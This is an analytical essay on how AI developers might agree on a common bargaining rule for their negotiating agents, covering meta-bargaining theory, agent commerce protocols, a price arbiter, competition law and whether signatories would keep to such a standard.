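A developer that expects to stay ahead has less reason to want any neutral rule, because stronger models tend to win better deals. If its agents would get 55% of the gains when haggling succeeds, an equal split benefits the developer only if more than 9% of talks would otherwise fail. About 1% of negotiations failed in Liang and Xu's study. At that rate, even a developer whose agents get 51% would do better without the rule, unless delays are harmful or the rare failures are disastrous.

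Rivals could offer the leader a weighted Nash rule that gives it the 55% it would have won anyway. Everyone would then avoid the losses from failed talks. But developers would have to agree on how strong each company's agents are and revise the weights as models change, so every release would start a new dispute. The argument from ignorance is therefore weakest for the leader, whose participation matters most. It works best before anyone has a secure lead, or for rare and dangerous disputes in which a small advantage in haggling matters little.

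### Letting each side name its own rule

Developers might not need to agree on a solution if they could agree on what to do when their solutions conflict. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, credit Eric van Damme with the first model of parties that bring different solutions to the same problem. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme (1986) proposed a procedure in which each party names a solution and claims what that solution gives it. If the claims conflict, the parties remove every outcome that gives either of them more than it claimed. They then apply their solutions to the remaining outcomes, and repeat the process if their claims still conflict.

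Suppose Alder and Birch are dividing time on the instrument. Alder names Nash's rule and claims 50, while Birch names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and claims 31.25. The claims conflict because meeting both would take more hours than are available.

1. The parties remove outcomes that give Alder more than 50 or Birch more than 31.25. The Nash outcome, (50, 25), is still available and still has the highest product, so Alder's claim does not change.
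2. Birch's rule has to use the new maximums of 50 and 31.25. It gives both parties the same fraction of those maximums, which moves its outcome from (37.5, 31.25) to about (44.4, 27.8).
3. Birch now claims only 27.8. With that as its new maximum, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome moves to about (47.4, 26.3).
4. The next two rounds give about (48.7, 25.6) and (49.4, 25.3), and the outcomes keep approaching (50, 25).

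Birch ends up with what Nash's rule would have given it at the start. Alder never has to lower its claim, because removing other outcomes doesn't move the Nash solution. Birch's claim depends on the highest gain Birch could hope for, which falls every round. If both companies had named the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, Alder could have raised its gain from 37.5 to 50 by switching to Nash's.

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* proves that only the Nash solution is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem under this procedure. When both parties name it, neither can do better by naming something else. This is an attractive answer to the regress because selfish developers who accepted the procedure would all choose the same rule without having to agree on what is fair.

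The theorem limits which solutions the parties may name. Each one must satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and *risk sensitivity*, which roughly means that a party does no worse when its counterpart becomes more risk-averse. The theorem excludes the egalitarian and utilitarian rules because they depend on the units of utility. If Birch could name the egalitarian rule, Alder would claim 50 and Birch 33.3. Removing the outcomes above each party's claim would leave both (50, 25) and (33.3, 33.3) available. Neither rule's choice would change, so the procedure would never end.

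*A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) presents a different game, in which parties may name any solution. This game also supports Nash's rule, and it works for any number of parties. It answers the complaint that van Damme's result depends on excluding some ideas of fairness in advance, although parties with those ideas would still have to agree to play Trockel's game.

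In *A note on van Damme's mechanism*, Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's procedure can reach wasteful outcomes. In the instrument example, if Alder names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and Birch names Nash's, they claim only 37.5 and 25 hours. Once they remove every outcome that gives either of them more than its claim, the best one left is (37.5, 25), and 12.5 hours go unused. Self-interested parties would not choose these rules, but developers who each named the rule they sincerely thought fair might. Naeve-Steinweg proposes a modified procedure that keeps van Damme's conclusion and has better properties.

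A more serious problem is that changing the procedure can change which rule wins. The economist Youngsub Chun modified van Damme's procedure so that Kalai–Smorodinsky becomes the only optimal choice, according to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), which proposes an improved version. Naeve-Steinweg's 1997 working paper, *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, modified Chun's procedure so that the egalitarian solution is the only one that is always an equilibrium. Alder would therefore favour van Damme's procedure, while Birch would want one of the others.

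Other procedures produce a compromise. The one in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining* (Anbarci and Yi, 1992) leaves the claims unchanged and improves the fallback step by step. In the instrument example, Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both give Alder at least 37.5 and Birch at least 25. If the parties treat those amounts as their new fallback, the remaining part of the frontier is a straight line, and both rules give its midpoint, (43.75, 28.1). The choice between this procedure and van Damme's would affect only 6.25 hours, compared with the 12.5 hours Alder and Birch originally disagreed about.

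The regress might therefore shrink as developers move from arguing about outcomes to arguing about procedures, but it doesn't have to. Choosing between van Damme's procedure and Chun's decides between the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes, so the developers would still disagree about all 12.5 hours. A committee could cite van Damme's theorem in support of Nash's rule, along with the two arguments by Trockel and Mariotti. But the theorem doesn't give a developer that prefers another rule a reason to accept van Damme's procedure.

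### A leader, a committee or the market

Developers can also settle on a rule without first agreeing on a theory of fairness. One of them could release agents that follow a rule and leave the others to adapt. Torges points out that once this leader has committed, a follower gains nothing by choosing a different rule. If the leader's agents follow the utilitarian rule and the follower is always in Birch's position, the follower gets 20 by adopting the same rule and nothing by insisting on another.

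This route is quick, but it gives the leader the rule it prefers. It also requires a clear leader, because in a close race developers may have to fix their agents' behaviour before seeing what their rivals have done. And because developers release new versions regularly, a follower might accept failed deals for a while in the hope that the leader will switch. Regulators could strengthen the leader's position by requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones, but Torges warns that this might encourage everyone to race to deploy first.

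Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner compared negotiation with unilateral moves in *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (1988). In their model, firms all want a common technical standard but prefer different ones. In a committee, firms talk until one gives in. In a market, a firm can commit to its own standard and hope the others follow, but two firms may commit to incompatible standards at the same time. Farrell and Saloner found that the committee is slower but more likely to produce a common standard, and that it does better overall even when speed is valuable.

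A simplified version of their comparison shows why. Suppose each of two developers gets 3 if both adopt its favourite rule, 2 if both adopt the other's, and nothing if they adopt different rules. Each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth. In the committee, each developer either insists or concedes. They meet again if both insist, and toss a coin if both concede. In the market, each developer either releases agents with its own rule or waits. If only one releases, the other follows, but if both release at once, they are stuck with incompatible agents.

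The table shows the results when each developer chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other unable to gain by being tougher or softer. It also covers a case where the choice of rule matters more, and each developer gets 4 from its own favourite rule and 1 from the other developer's.

| Route and payoffs | Average number of rounds | Chance of a common rule | Average value to each developer |
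|---|---|---|---|
| Committee, 3 or 2 | 2.9 | 100% | 2.09 |
| Market, 3 or 2 | 1.5 | 74% | 1.75 |
| Committee, 4 or 1 | 14.8 | 100% | 1.05 |
| Market, 4 or 1 | 1.1 | 39% | 0.97 |

The committee does better in both cases, but it wastes a lot of time when the developers care more about which rule wins. They could get 2.5 each by tossing a coin at the first meeting, but delay leaves them with little more than they would have had by conceding immediately. A committee that cannot agree on a principle might therefore do well to choose at random among two or three acceptable rules, provided its members agree on the list and the odds.

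Timothy Simcoe found evidence of this kind of delay in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), which examines the Internet Engineering Task Force, the developer of many of the internet's technical standards. The Task Force's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe links the slowdown to conflicts over who would benefit as the internet became commercial. Its early members included many academic engineers with little money at stake. Similarly, AI developers may find it much easier to write a bargaining standard before companies have built businesses around how their agents negotiate.

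Farrell and Saloner also studied a mixed system, in which firms negotiate but can still act alone. They found that it improves on the committee, because a firm that moves first can end a stalemate. For AI developers, a committee might discuss several rules while a large developer releases agents that follow one of them. The arrangement gives the large developer more influence, so smaller ones might prefer the slower committee.

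A neutral standards body could also choose the solution and let developers accept or reject it. Border and Segal (1997), as summarised by Vartiainen (2007), set out conditions on how an arbitrator should rank bargaining solutions, and their analysis favours Nash's rule. This approach would keep developers from proposing rules that help themselves. They would still have to trust the body and agree that its conditions are right, and a developer that expected to lose could decline to take part.

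If developers don't coordinate, a common rule might still emerge through trial and error. Torges imagines two companies whose agents bargain badly with each other, so engineers adjust them with each release until the failures stop. Joint training environments or tournaments could provide feedback before deployment. This works only if early failures do little enough damage that developers can learn from them, and if development is gradual enough for the lessons to carry over.

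There is also little reason to expect any particular rule to emerge if developers leave the choice to the market. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, asks which outcomes a society can most easily sustain as a norm when people can depart from it at a cost. Depending on the assumptions about what people can do, the answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of the money or something else.

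### Why a lasting standard is harder to agree on

Developers have more reason to fight over a standard if they expect it to last. James Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that governments trying to cooperate must agree on terms and then make sure that everyone keeps to them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement becomes easier, because a government that cheats has more future cooperation to lose. But the terms will also apply for longer, so each government has more reason to hold out for better ones.

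Suppose a leader's utilitarian rule gives a follower 20 with each generation of agents, while the egalitarian rule would give it 33.3. Until the two developers use the same rule, their agents get nothing from each other. If the standard will last five generations, the follower can hold out for two and break even, provided the leader then gives in. If it will last twenty, the follower can hold out for eight. The leader can hold out about as long, since it would get 60 per generation under its own rule and 33.3 under the follower's. Both might therefore hold out for years, even though each would be better off with either rule from the start.

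Developers could lower the stakes by giving the standard an expiry date. A company that did badly under the first version could try to change it later, so it would have less reason to block the agreement. By the expiry date, however, everyone would know more about which rule suits them, and the ignorance that helped them reach the first agreement might be gone. A short-lived standard also gives signatories less future cooperation to lose if they cheat, especially as the expiry date approaches.

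## What standards bodies and competition law allow

After choosing a rule, developers would still need to write it into something all their agents use, without breaking the laws that limit cooperation between rivals. The technical part has become easier since 2025, because companies have published open protocols for agents that buy things and hand work to one another. These protocols mostly leave prices to the seller.

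### What the protocols cover

Earlier standards for software agents dealt with negotiation more directly. In 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), which formed in 1996 and later joined the engineering body IEEE, standardised a procedure called Contract Net. One agent asks others for proposals by a deadline. Each replies with an offer or a refusal, and the first agent accepts the offers it wants. Contract Net fixes the order of the messages but lets each agent decide what to offer and accept, so two agents could both follow it and still insist on different prices as fair.

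Official bodies have worked on peripheral parts of the same problem. The international standard ISO/IEC 15944-1 treats negotiation as one of five phases of an electronic transaction. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with an emphasis on security, identity and interoperability.

The closest modern counterpart to FIPA's work is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the four things the protocol standardises: a card that identifies an agent and lists its abilities, a task, a message and the product of the task. Agents can put a price in a message, but A2A has no rule for agreeing on one. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists negotiation among its goals, but the negotiation is over whether to exchange text, files or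 structured data.

"Negotiation" has a similar meaning in the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google and Shopify developed with several retailers. A shopping agent and a business each publish the versions and features they support, and negotiating means finding the ones they share. UCP covers messages, identity and payment options for shopping. Discounts are an optional extension that changes the total at checkout.

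OpenAI and Stripe developed a second shopping standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP). Under ACP's *Architecture*, the seller calculates the price, including any discount, and the agent can accept it or leave. The agent pays with a token restricted by amount, currency, merchant and time.

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) mainly covers an agent's authority to spend. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who won't be present for a purchase first approves a set of limits through an interface that no language model controls. The agent assembles a purchase within those limits and signs it with its own key. The merchant uses ordinary code to check the purchase against the limits, because the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. The signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute, but AP2 does not specify how to resolve one.

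A business also needs to know that it is dealing with an agent. Meta and the customer service company Sierra designed the Personal Agent Protocol for this purpose. According to The Paypers' *Meta and Sierra develop AI agent protocol*, customers choose whether their agent may only read their account or also make changes, and payments may be added later. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra's Poppy Lets Customers Set Limits for AI Agents* lists OpenAI, Visa and 33 others as design partners. The protocol is still at draft 0.1, and some businesses prefer to keep agents out. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse agent in September 2026, and in October JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from directly accessing customer accounts, according to Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026).

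In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched a separate standard for legal recourse, the Legal Context Protocol (LCP), with Google, IBM and others as contributors. Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires one field, the web address of a downloadable file containing a service's legal terms. Services can add a way to resolve disputes. An agent can also check the terms against a digital fingerprint. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* proposes recording this fingerprint with the payment so that either side can later prove which terms applied.

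| Protocol | What it covers | How the parties arrive at a price |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | Messages, identity | However the agents choose |
| UCP | Shopping messages, identity, payment options | The business sets it, with optional discounts |
| ACP | Checkout messages, payment | The seller calculates it |
| AP2 | Authority, payment, evidence for disputes | The merchant sets it |
| Personal Agent Protocol | Identity, authority | Outside its scope |
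| LCP | Legal terms, recourse | Outside its scope |

Rivals have agreed on these formats quickly. IBM merged a competing protocol into A2A four months after A2A's release. In April 2026, Stripe joined the council that steers UCP, although it had helped create ACP (Shopifreaks, *Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, and Stripe joined the Universal Commerce Protocol*, 2026). This is only mildly encouraging for a bargaining standard, because a common message format leaves nobody much worse off, while a bargaining rule affects how much money each side gets in every deal.

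### Where a bargaining rule would fit

Developers could add a bargaining rule to these protocols without replacing any of them. UCP lets a company define an extension under its own web domain, and the extension becomes active only if both sides support it. AP2 allows new kinds of limits on an agent's authority if whoever adds one specifies its type, its data format and an algorithm for checking it. A user could therefore authorise an agent to pay up to $1,000, but only at a price set by a named rule. The text of the rule could go in the file of legal terms that LCP points to.

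This works only if the two sides' lists overlap, as with the flexible agents that Stastny and colleagues tested. If the lists had more than one rule in common, the agents would still need a way to choose one. In A2A, an agent's card lists its connection types in order of preference, and an agent contacting it uses the first type on that list that it supports.

The same method would work badly for bargaining rules. Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents both accept the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules for dividing time on the laboratory instrument, but Alder's agent lists Nash first and Birch's lists Kalai–Smorodinsky first. Alder would get 50 hours if Birch's agent made contact, but 37.5 hours if Alder's agent did. The convention for whose list takes priority hardly matters when choosing a connection, but here it would decide who gets 12.5 hours of instrument time.

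### A small working case

The technology company Cognizant has built a shared bargaining rule into software. *A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026), by its chief AI officer, Babak Hodjat, describes a program that sits between a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. The agents can search and talk freely, but only the program can set a binding price. It takes the buyer's private maximum price and a sealed bid from the seller's software containing the lowest price the seller will accept.

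Let B be the buyer's ceiling, S the seller's floor and U the lower of B and the seller's catalogue price. If S is no higher than U, the arbiter chooses the price that maximises

(U − price) × (price − S)

This is Nash's rule with equal weights, and because both gains are in money, the price is the midpoint between U and S. In Cognizant's example, a traveller will pay up to $1,000 for a package with a catalogue price of $1,050, and the seller will accept $910. U is therefore $1,000 and S is $910, so the price is ($1,000 + $910) / 2 = $955, which leaves each side $45 better off than with no deal. The traveller must still approve the offer before any payment. If the traveller would pay no more than $900, the arbiter would report that no agreement was possible.

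Under a protocol where the seller posts the catalogue price, the traveller would refuse to pay $1,050. The sale would not happen, and the two sides would miss out on a gain of $90.

Capping U at the catalogue price makes the midpoint rule less neutral than it looks. If the package were listed at $960, U would be $960 and the price would fall to $935. The traveller would then be $65 below the ceiling, while the seller would be only $25 above the floor. The arbiter measures the traveller's gain against buying at the catalogue price and the seller's gain against making no sale, but these two outcomes can't both happen if the talks fail. The cap is still a sensible protection for consumers, who are unlikely to accept a negotiated price above the advertised one, but it lets a line of code settle which fallback applies to the traveller.

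The arbiter's price can also reveal the other party's limit. A seller with a floor of $910 that sees a price of $955 can double the price and subtract its floor to find the buyer's reported limit of $1,000. Hodjat acknowledges that prices can leak information in this way, and that a party may gain by misreporting its limit. Cognizant's *How AI Agents Can Negotiate and Transact on the Open Agentic Web* (2026) applies the arbiter to a fictional hotel. It restricts repeated negotiations over the same booking so that an agent cannot keep changing its offer to find the hotel's limit, but one successful negotiation is enough to reveal it.

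Both versions are a vendor's demonstrations, and Cognizant doesn't report how often the arbiter saves a deal that would otherwise fail or whether rival companies would accept it. They are useful mainly because they show that developers can put a formula in separate code that both agents call, instead of training it into a language model. This is much like the bargaining module that Torges imagined a third party selling. But the code handles only price, on which most of the candidate rules agree. The rules would disagree again if the agents also negotiated terms such as quality, timing and cancellation. Hodjat himself sees no reason to assume that one mechanism will suit every transaction.

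### One company's norms

Anthropic is reportedly considering norms for how its agents represent people. All accounts of its work on "negotiating norms" come from an October 2026 *Financial Times* report that relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment. NDTV Profit reports that, besides consulting law firms, the company is considering how often an agent should ask its user for guidance and how much it should trust other companies' agents. It has also explored having users sign a digital document that states an agent's instructions and the rules it must follow.

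Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place* compares that document to a mandate in French law, which lets one person act for another only within stated limits. AP2's signed spending limits similarly establish what an agent may agree to, but they do not determine which of the permitted deals is fair.

Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* adds a suggestion from Anthropic's researchers that agents might need certification, as financial advisers do, and a test of whether they have understood their clients. Certification could become common to the industry, but for now these are one company's ideas about its own product. Anthropic could adopt most of them alone, because an agent that consults its user at the right moment is useful whatever agent it meets, while the usefulness of a bargaining solution depends on the other agent.

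The comparison with lawyers also has limits. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact while representing a client, but the official commentary says that statements about price, or about what settlement a client would accept, ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. A lawyer may therefore be able to bluff about the number that Cognizant's arbiter needs. Norms based on legal practice could make agents more trustworthy without giving them a common way to divide gains.

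### When a shared formula raises prices

A buyer and a seller who agree to split the difference have made an ordinary contract. The legal risk comes from rival sellers using the same rule. Suppose three hotels offer equivalent rooms to a traveller who will pay up to $1,000. The hotels' minimum prices are $800, $850 and $910, and their catalogue prices are all above $1,000. If Cognizant's arbiter deals with each hotel separately, it produces offers of $900, $925 and $955, and the traveller takes the room for $900.

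Without the arbiter, the hotels might undercut each other. The second hotel would go as low as $850, so the first would have to offer slightly less to win the booking. A standard could also treat the second hotel's best price as the traveller's fallback. The first hotel and the traveller would then split the difference between $850 and $800.

| How the hotels set the price | What the traveller pays |
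|---|---|
| Midpoint, ignoring rival offers | $900 |
| Hotels undercut each other | Just under $850 |
| Midpoint, with the best rival price as the fallback | $825 |

To offer $850 through the arbiter, the first hotel would have to state a floor of $700, which is $100 below its real one. A standard that required truthful floors would forbid this, so a rule meant to keep agents honest could also stop sellers from cutting prices. The midpoint doesn't always hurt buyers. If the other two hotels would not go below $950, the traveller would do better with the arbiter's $900 than with undercutting. But a court would still ask why competing hotels had agreed to ignore each other's prices.

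### How US law treats formulas and shared software

US courts treat price fixing between competitors as illegal without asking whether it did harm. They judge most other agreements by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Agreeing on a formula instead of a price does not avoid the stricter rule. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that competitors who agree on a formula tying their prices to the market are fixing prices. In *Catalano v. Target Sales* (1980), it extended the stricter rule to beer wholesalers who had agreed to stop selling to retailers on credit, because credit terms are part of the price.

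Cases about pricing software often depend on whether the competitors agreed to anything. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of inflating rates by licensing the same software. A federal appeals court ruled for the hotels. The hotels had separate agreements with the software company, did not pool confidential information through the product, and could ignore its recommendations.

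Landlords who used RealPage's software were in a weaker position, because it used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents. The Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024. Under the settlement the two proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data when recommending rents, and could train its models on such data only if it was at least 12 months old.

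Hotels that separately chose to use a bargaining arbiter would look more like the hotels in *Gibson*, provided the arbiter did not disclose one hotel's minimum price to another. If the hotels agreed among themselves to sell only at the arbiter's price, they would be much closer to price fixing. A standard signed by AI developers falls somewhere between these cases. Because the agreement is open, a plaintiff would not have to infer that it exists, but would still have to connect the hotels to it, since the developers who signed it don't sell the rooms.

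California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, defines a "common pricing algorithm" as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The law forbids using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing someone into adopting the price or term it recommends, but does not ban these algorithms outright. It also reduces the amount of detail a plaintiff needs to bring a case.

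Cognizant's arbiter, as described, seems to fall outside that definition, because it computes each price from the buyer's ceiling and one seller's own figures. The version that uses rival offers as the traveller's fallback would probably fall inside it, even though it gives the traveller the lowest price of the three. Falling inside the definition would not make it illegal, but developers would have to be careful about enforcement, because companies could claim coercion if a standard penalised them for refusing the computed price.

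### Standards in European law

European competition law is more permissive toward technical standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard will normally not restrict competition if anyone can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies can get access on fair terms, and nobody has to comply. A committee of AI developers could meet the first three conditions fairly easily.

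The last condition is harder to meet, because a bargaining solution is useful only if the agents on both sides apply it. A binding standard is not automatically illegal, but developers would have to assess its effects on competition. The same guidelines treat standard contract terms that directly influence prices, such as recommended prices or rebates, as restrictive by their very nature. A formula that computes the price of a hotel room is hard to distinguish from such a term. Developers could argue for an exemption because the formula creates benefits and gives consumers a fair share of them. They would need evidence such as a trip that sells for $955 when it would otherwise not have sold at all.

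Companies can also join an unlawful arrangement through software, without signing anything. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a booking system used by Lithuanian travel agencies sent them a message about a 3% cap on online discounts and built the cap into the system. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies aware of the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they had distanced themselves, for example by objecting publicly. An update to a bargaining standard that limited how far sellers' agents could concede would create the same legal risk for every merchant that installed it.

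### Competition between the developers

AI developers can compete on how well their agents bargain. Stronger Claude models got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal, and a customer might reasonably pay for that advantage. If every developer agreed to apply the same bargaining formula, customers would lose a reason to choose one agent over another.

In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for an agreement of this kind. It found that German carmakers had used technical meetings to avoid competing on emissions cleaning, partly by agreeing on tank sizes for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Their cars met the legal minimum, but the manufacturers had agreed not to do better. AI developers could reply that skill at haggling mostly moves money from one customer to another, while cleaner exhaust benefits everyone. That is a good argument for rules that protect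 weaker parties, but it might not persuade a regulator that rivals should decide the matter among themselves.

The way a committee reaches its decision can also create liability. Makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join the US National Fire Protection Association and vote in 1980 against approving plastic conduit, which lost by 394 votes to 390. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that this conduct was not immune from competition law. A large developer that filled a standards committee with its supporters to get the bargaining rule its customers prefer would run a similar risk.

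Competition law is therefore the biggest obstacle in everyday trade, where a standard is least needed. A rule for rare, dangerous disputes that have nothing to do with prices raises fewer competition concerns. For commerce, the safest design would be a voluntary rule for individual pairs of buyers and sellers. Each party would set its own limits, no seller would see a rival's confidential figures, and sellers would be free to offer less than the computed price. Those freedoms also make the standard easier to abandon, so developers would need another reason to follow it.

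## Whether signatories would keep to the standard

Developers will follow a voluntary standard only if they do better by following it than by leaving it. Torges argues they usually would. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gains by breaking an agreement, so someone has to monitor both players. In a game like Bach or Stravinsky, a player who breaks the agreement does worse, because they end up at a concert alone. Torges therefore expects agreements on compatible agents to be largely self-enforcing, a point he takes from a 1985 work by the political scientist Duncan Snidal.

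The joint venture fits this description. If the standard prescribes plan S, each company gets 2 million. If the first company instead sends an agent that commits to plan B, the plans don't match and the company gets nothing, so it has no reason to cheat even if nobody would find out.

Torges allows for some exceptions. A developer might sign and then balk at the cost of implementing the agreement, or its new leaders might value the agreement less than the old ones did. He also lists policies for punishing defections among the things developers might agree on, and a fully self-enforcing agreement would not need these. Whether developers need such policies depends mostly on the games their agents play.

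### When an agent gains by breaking the rule

The outcome of a bargaining solution is self-enforcing only if it is an equilibrium. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each keep a record of faults in their laboratory instrument, and their agents decide at the same time whether to share it. Each company gains 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, it gets nothing and the other gets 4. Under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules, both should share. But this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so each agent does better by withholding its record, whatever the other does.

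Dividing the instrument's hours can raise the same problem. Nash's rule gives Alder 50 hours, but Alder could use 60. Alder can gain 10 hours by overstaying if each company is relied on to stop on time, but not if a booking system locks the schedule once the agents agree.

Sharing records can be an equilibrium if agents exchange them repeatedly. Suppose that after each exchange there is a fixed chance of another, and that each agent stops sharing for good once the other withholds. Each agent then does better by sharing than by withholding if the chance of another exchange is above one-third. Clifton calls an equilibrium a self-enforcing contract because each agent wants to do its part if it believes the others will do theirs.

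### When the other side gives way

Breaking the standard hurts the company that breaks it only if the other side doesn't adjust. Suppose the standard calls for plan S, but the second company's agent can see that the first company's agent has committed to B. The second agent can refuse and get nothing, or give way and get 1 million. If it is more than 50% likely to give way, the first company expects more than 2 million from breaking the standard.

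Repeated play adds to the temptation to depart from the standard, just as it can lead developers to hold out for a favourable one. A company may accept months without income if it expects the other company to give way afterwards.

Software has an advantage over people here, because a developer can train an agent in advance to refuse, even when refusing leaves it worse off. But in the experiments by Stastny and colleagues, flexibility helped mismatched agents cooperate and also made them easier to exploit. A standard could avoid some of this trade-off by making agents rigid with other signatories' agents and flexible only with outside agents. The agents would then need a reliable way to tell the two apart.

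### Agents that follow the same rule and still collide

Even two faithful signatories can fail to coordinate. Clifton illustrates the problem with an endlessly repeated game of Chicken, in which each player wants the other to back down and both suffer if neither does. If the players take turns backing down, their average payoffs are 1.75 and 0.5. To equalize the averages, the player who gets 1.75 would have to back down twelve times for every seven times the other does.

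Suppose the developers agree on equal payoffs. Their rule requires twelve rounds of one outcome for every seven of the other but does not set the order, and there are 50,388 ways to arrange a cycle of 19 rounds. Two agents that follow different orders will keep colliding, although each is maximising the agreed welfare function. The agents might also agree on the order but expect punishments of different lengths. If one thinks a punishment should last five rounds and the other thinks two is the limit, the second may treat the last three as a new offence.

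In the discussion under Clifton's post, a reader argued that such failures arise only when agents don't know who their partner is, and that developers can in principle ensure they know. That works for two agents designed as a pair, but it is harder for a product that will meet thousands of other agents in situations nobody anticipated. A standard could prescribe the order for common situations and a way to choose one for the rest, such as a shared random number.

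### What a standard has to specify

An agent needs a way to distinguish these accidents from cheating. Stastny and colleagues define a *norm* as the prescribed behaviour for each player, a test that each player applies to everything it has observed so far, and a punishment. The agent follows the prescribed behaviour as long as the test finds no deviation, and switches to the punishment when it finds one.

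For the instrument, the prescribed behaviour could be to claim the hours that Nash's rule gives the agent. The test could flag an agent that claims at least two hours too many in three of its last ten bargains, and the punishment could be a month without a deal. If the standard left out the test, each developer would write its own, and an honest agent could fail another developer's test. If it left out the punishment, Alder's agent could claim 55 hours every month, and Birch's agent would have no agreed response except to accept or walk away.

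Some norms need no separate punishment for deviating. In the repeated joint venture, for example, one norm is for each agent always to choose B, even if the other deviates. The deviating agent then gets nothing until it returns to B. Torges's argument describes this case best. But when Alder and Birch exchange fault records, an agent that kept sharing after the other cheated would reward the cheater.

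Stastny and colleagues also allow for norms about how to switch between norms. For example, a standard might require an agent whose counterpart uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule to ask which version of the standard the counterpart has before treating the mismatch as a violation.

### Sending a tougher agent

A developer can also break the agreement before any bargaining starts, by changing its agents' goals. Economists call this *strategic delegation*. Schelling recognised in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a party can gain by committing to aims other than its own, and John Vickers applied the idea to companies in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985).

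Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, modelled two firms whose owners care only about profit. Each owner hires a manager and rewards the manager for increasing

α × profit + (1 − α) × sales

where α is the weight the owner puts on profit. The managers see each other's contracts and then decide how much to produce. A manager who is rewarded for sales produces more than would otherwise be profitable, and the rival manager responds by producing less. Each owner therefore puts some weight on sales, despite having no interest in sales as such.

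Software agents give their users the same opportunity. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied firms whose learning agents repeatedly choose how much to produce. Each firm reports a production cost to its own agent, which tries to maximize profit based on that figure. In their example, the true cost is 1/2 for both firms. The table shows the firms' real profits, scaled so that each earns 100 when both report their true cost.

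| What the firms tell their agents | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report the true cost, 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
| The first reports 3/8, the second reports 1/2 | 112.5 | 56.3 |
| Both report 2/5 | 72 | 72 |

The first firm gains by misleading its own agent, because the agent then produces more and the other agent produces less. Once both firms do this, neither can gain by changing its report, and both are worse off than if they had reported honestly. Fershtman and Judd's formula gives the same result for these costs. Each owner would put a weight of 0.8 on profit, which makes a manager treat a cost of 0.5 as if it were 0.4.

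Developers who sign a standard could face the same temptation. Suppose two agents have to divide a profit of 100, and the standard gives each side 50. One developer starts selling tougher agents that refuse anything below 60. If signatories' agents accept the remaining 40, the tougher agents' customers get 10 more per deal than under the standard, and other developers will want to sell tough agents too. But when two tough agents meet, their demands add up to 120, so they can't agree and both get nothing.

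Signatories' agents could remove the temptation by refusing the demand for 60 often enough. If they accept it less than five times in six, a tough agent gets less than 50 on average, and its customers would do better with an ordinary one. An agent that refuses loses 40 each time, but it doesn't have to refuse every time.

A developer gains more from making its agents tough when other agents know about it. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts, and argue that each owner would want its manager's incentives to be common knowledge. If a developer hides its agents' toughness, the other agent still insists on 50 and the deal fails. Advertising the toughness would warn other agents, but it would also give the standards body evidence of a violation. Over many deals, though, other agents could learn which developer's products don't back down, without any announcement.

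In a bargain over a fixed profit, each side is tempted to be tougher, because a side that won't lower its demand leaves the other to choose between less and nothing. The temptation isn't always to be tougher in other games. When firms compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that owners prefer managers who keep sales low, because a manager known to charge high prices encourages the rival to do the same. Kolumbus and Nisan also describe a game in which misreporting leaves both users better off.

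### Customers who change the agent

A developer can comply and still have customers who don't, since a customer can tell an agent to hold out for more. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Aggressive instructions had little effect in Project Deal. Anthropic doubts that its agents were ignoring instructions, since one told to talk like a cowboy down on his luck did so throughout. But Liang and Xu cite experiments by Imas and colleagues (2025) in which the results of delegated bargaining still varied substantially depending on who had delegated it.

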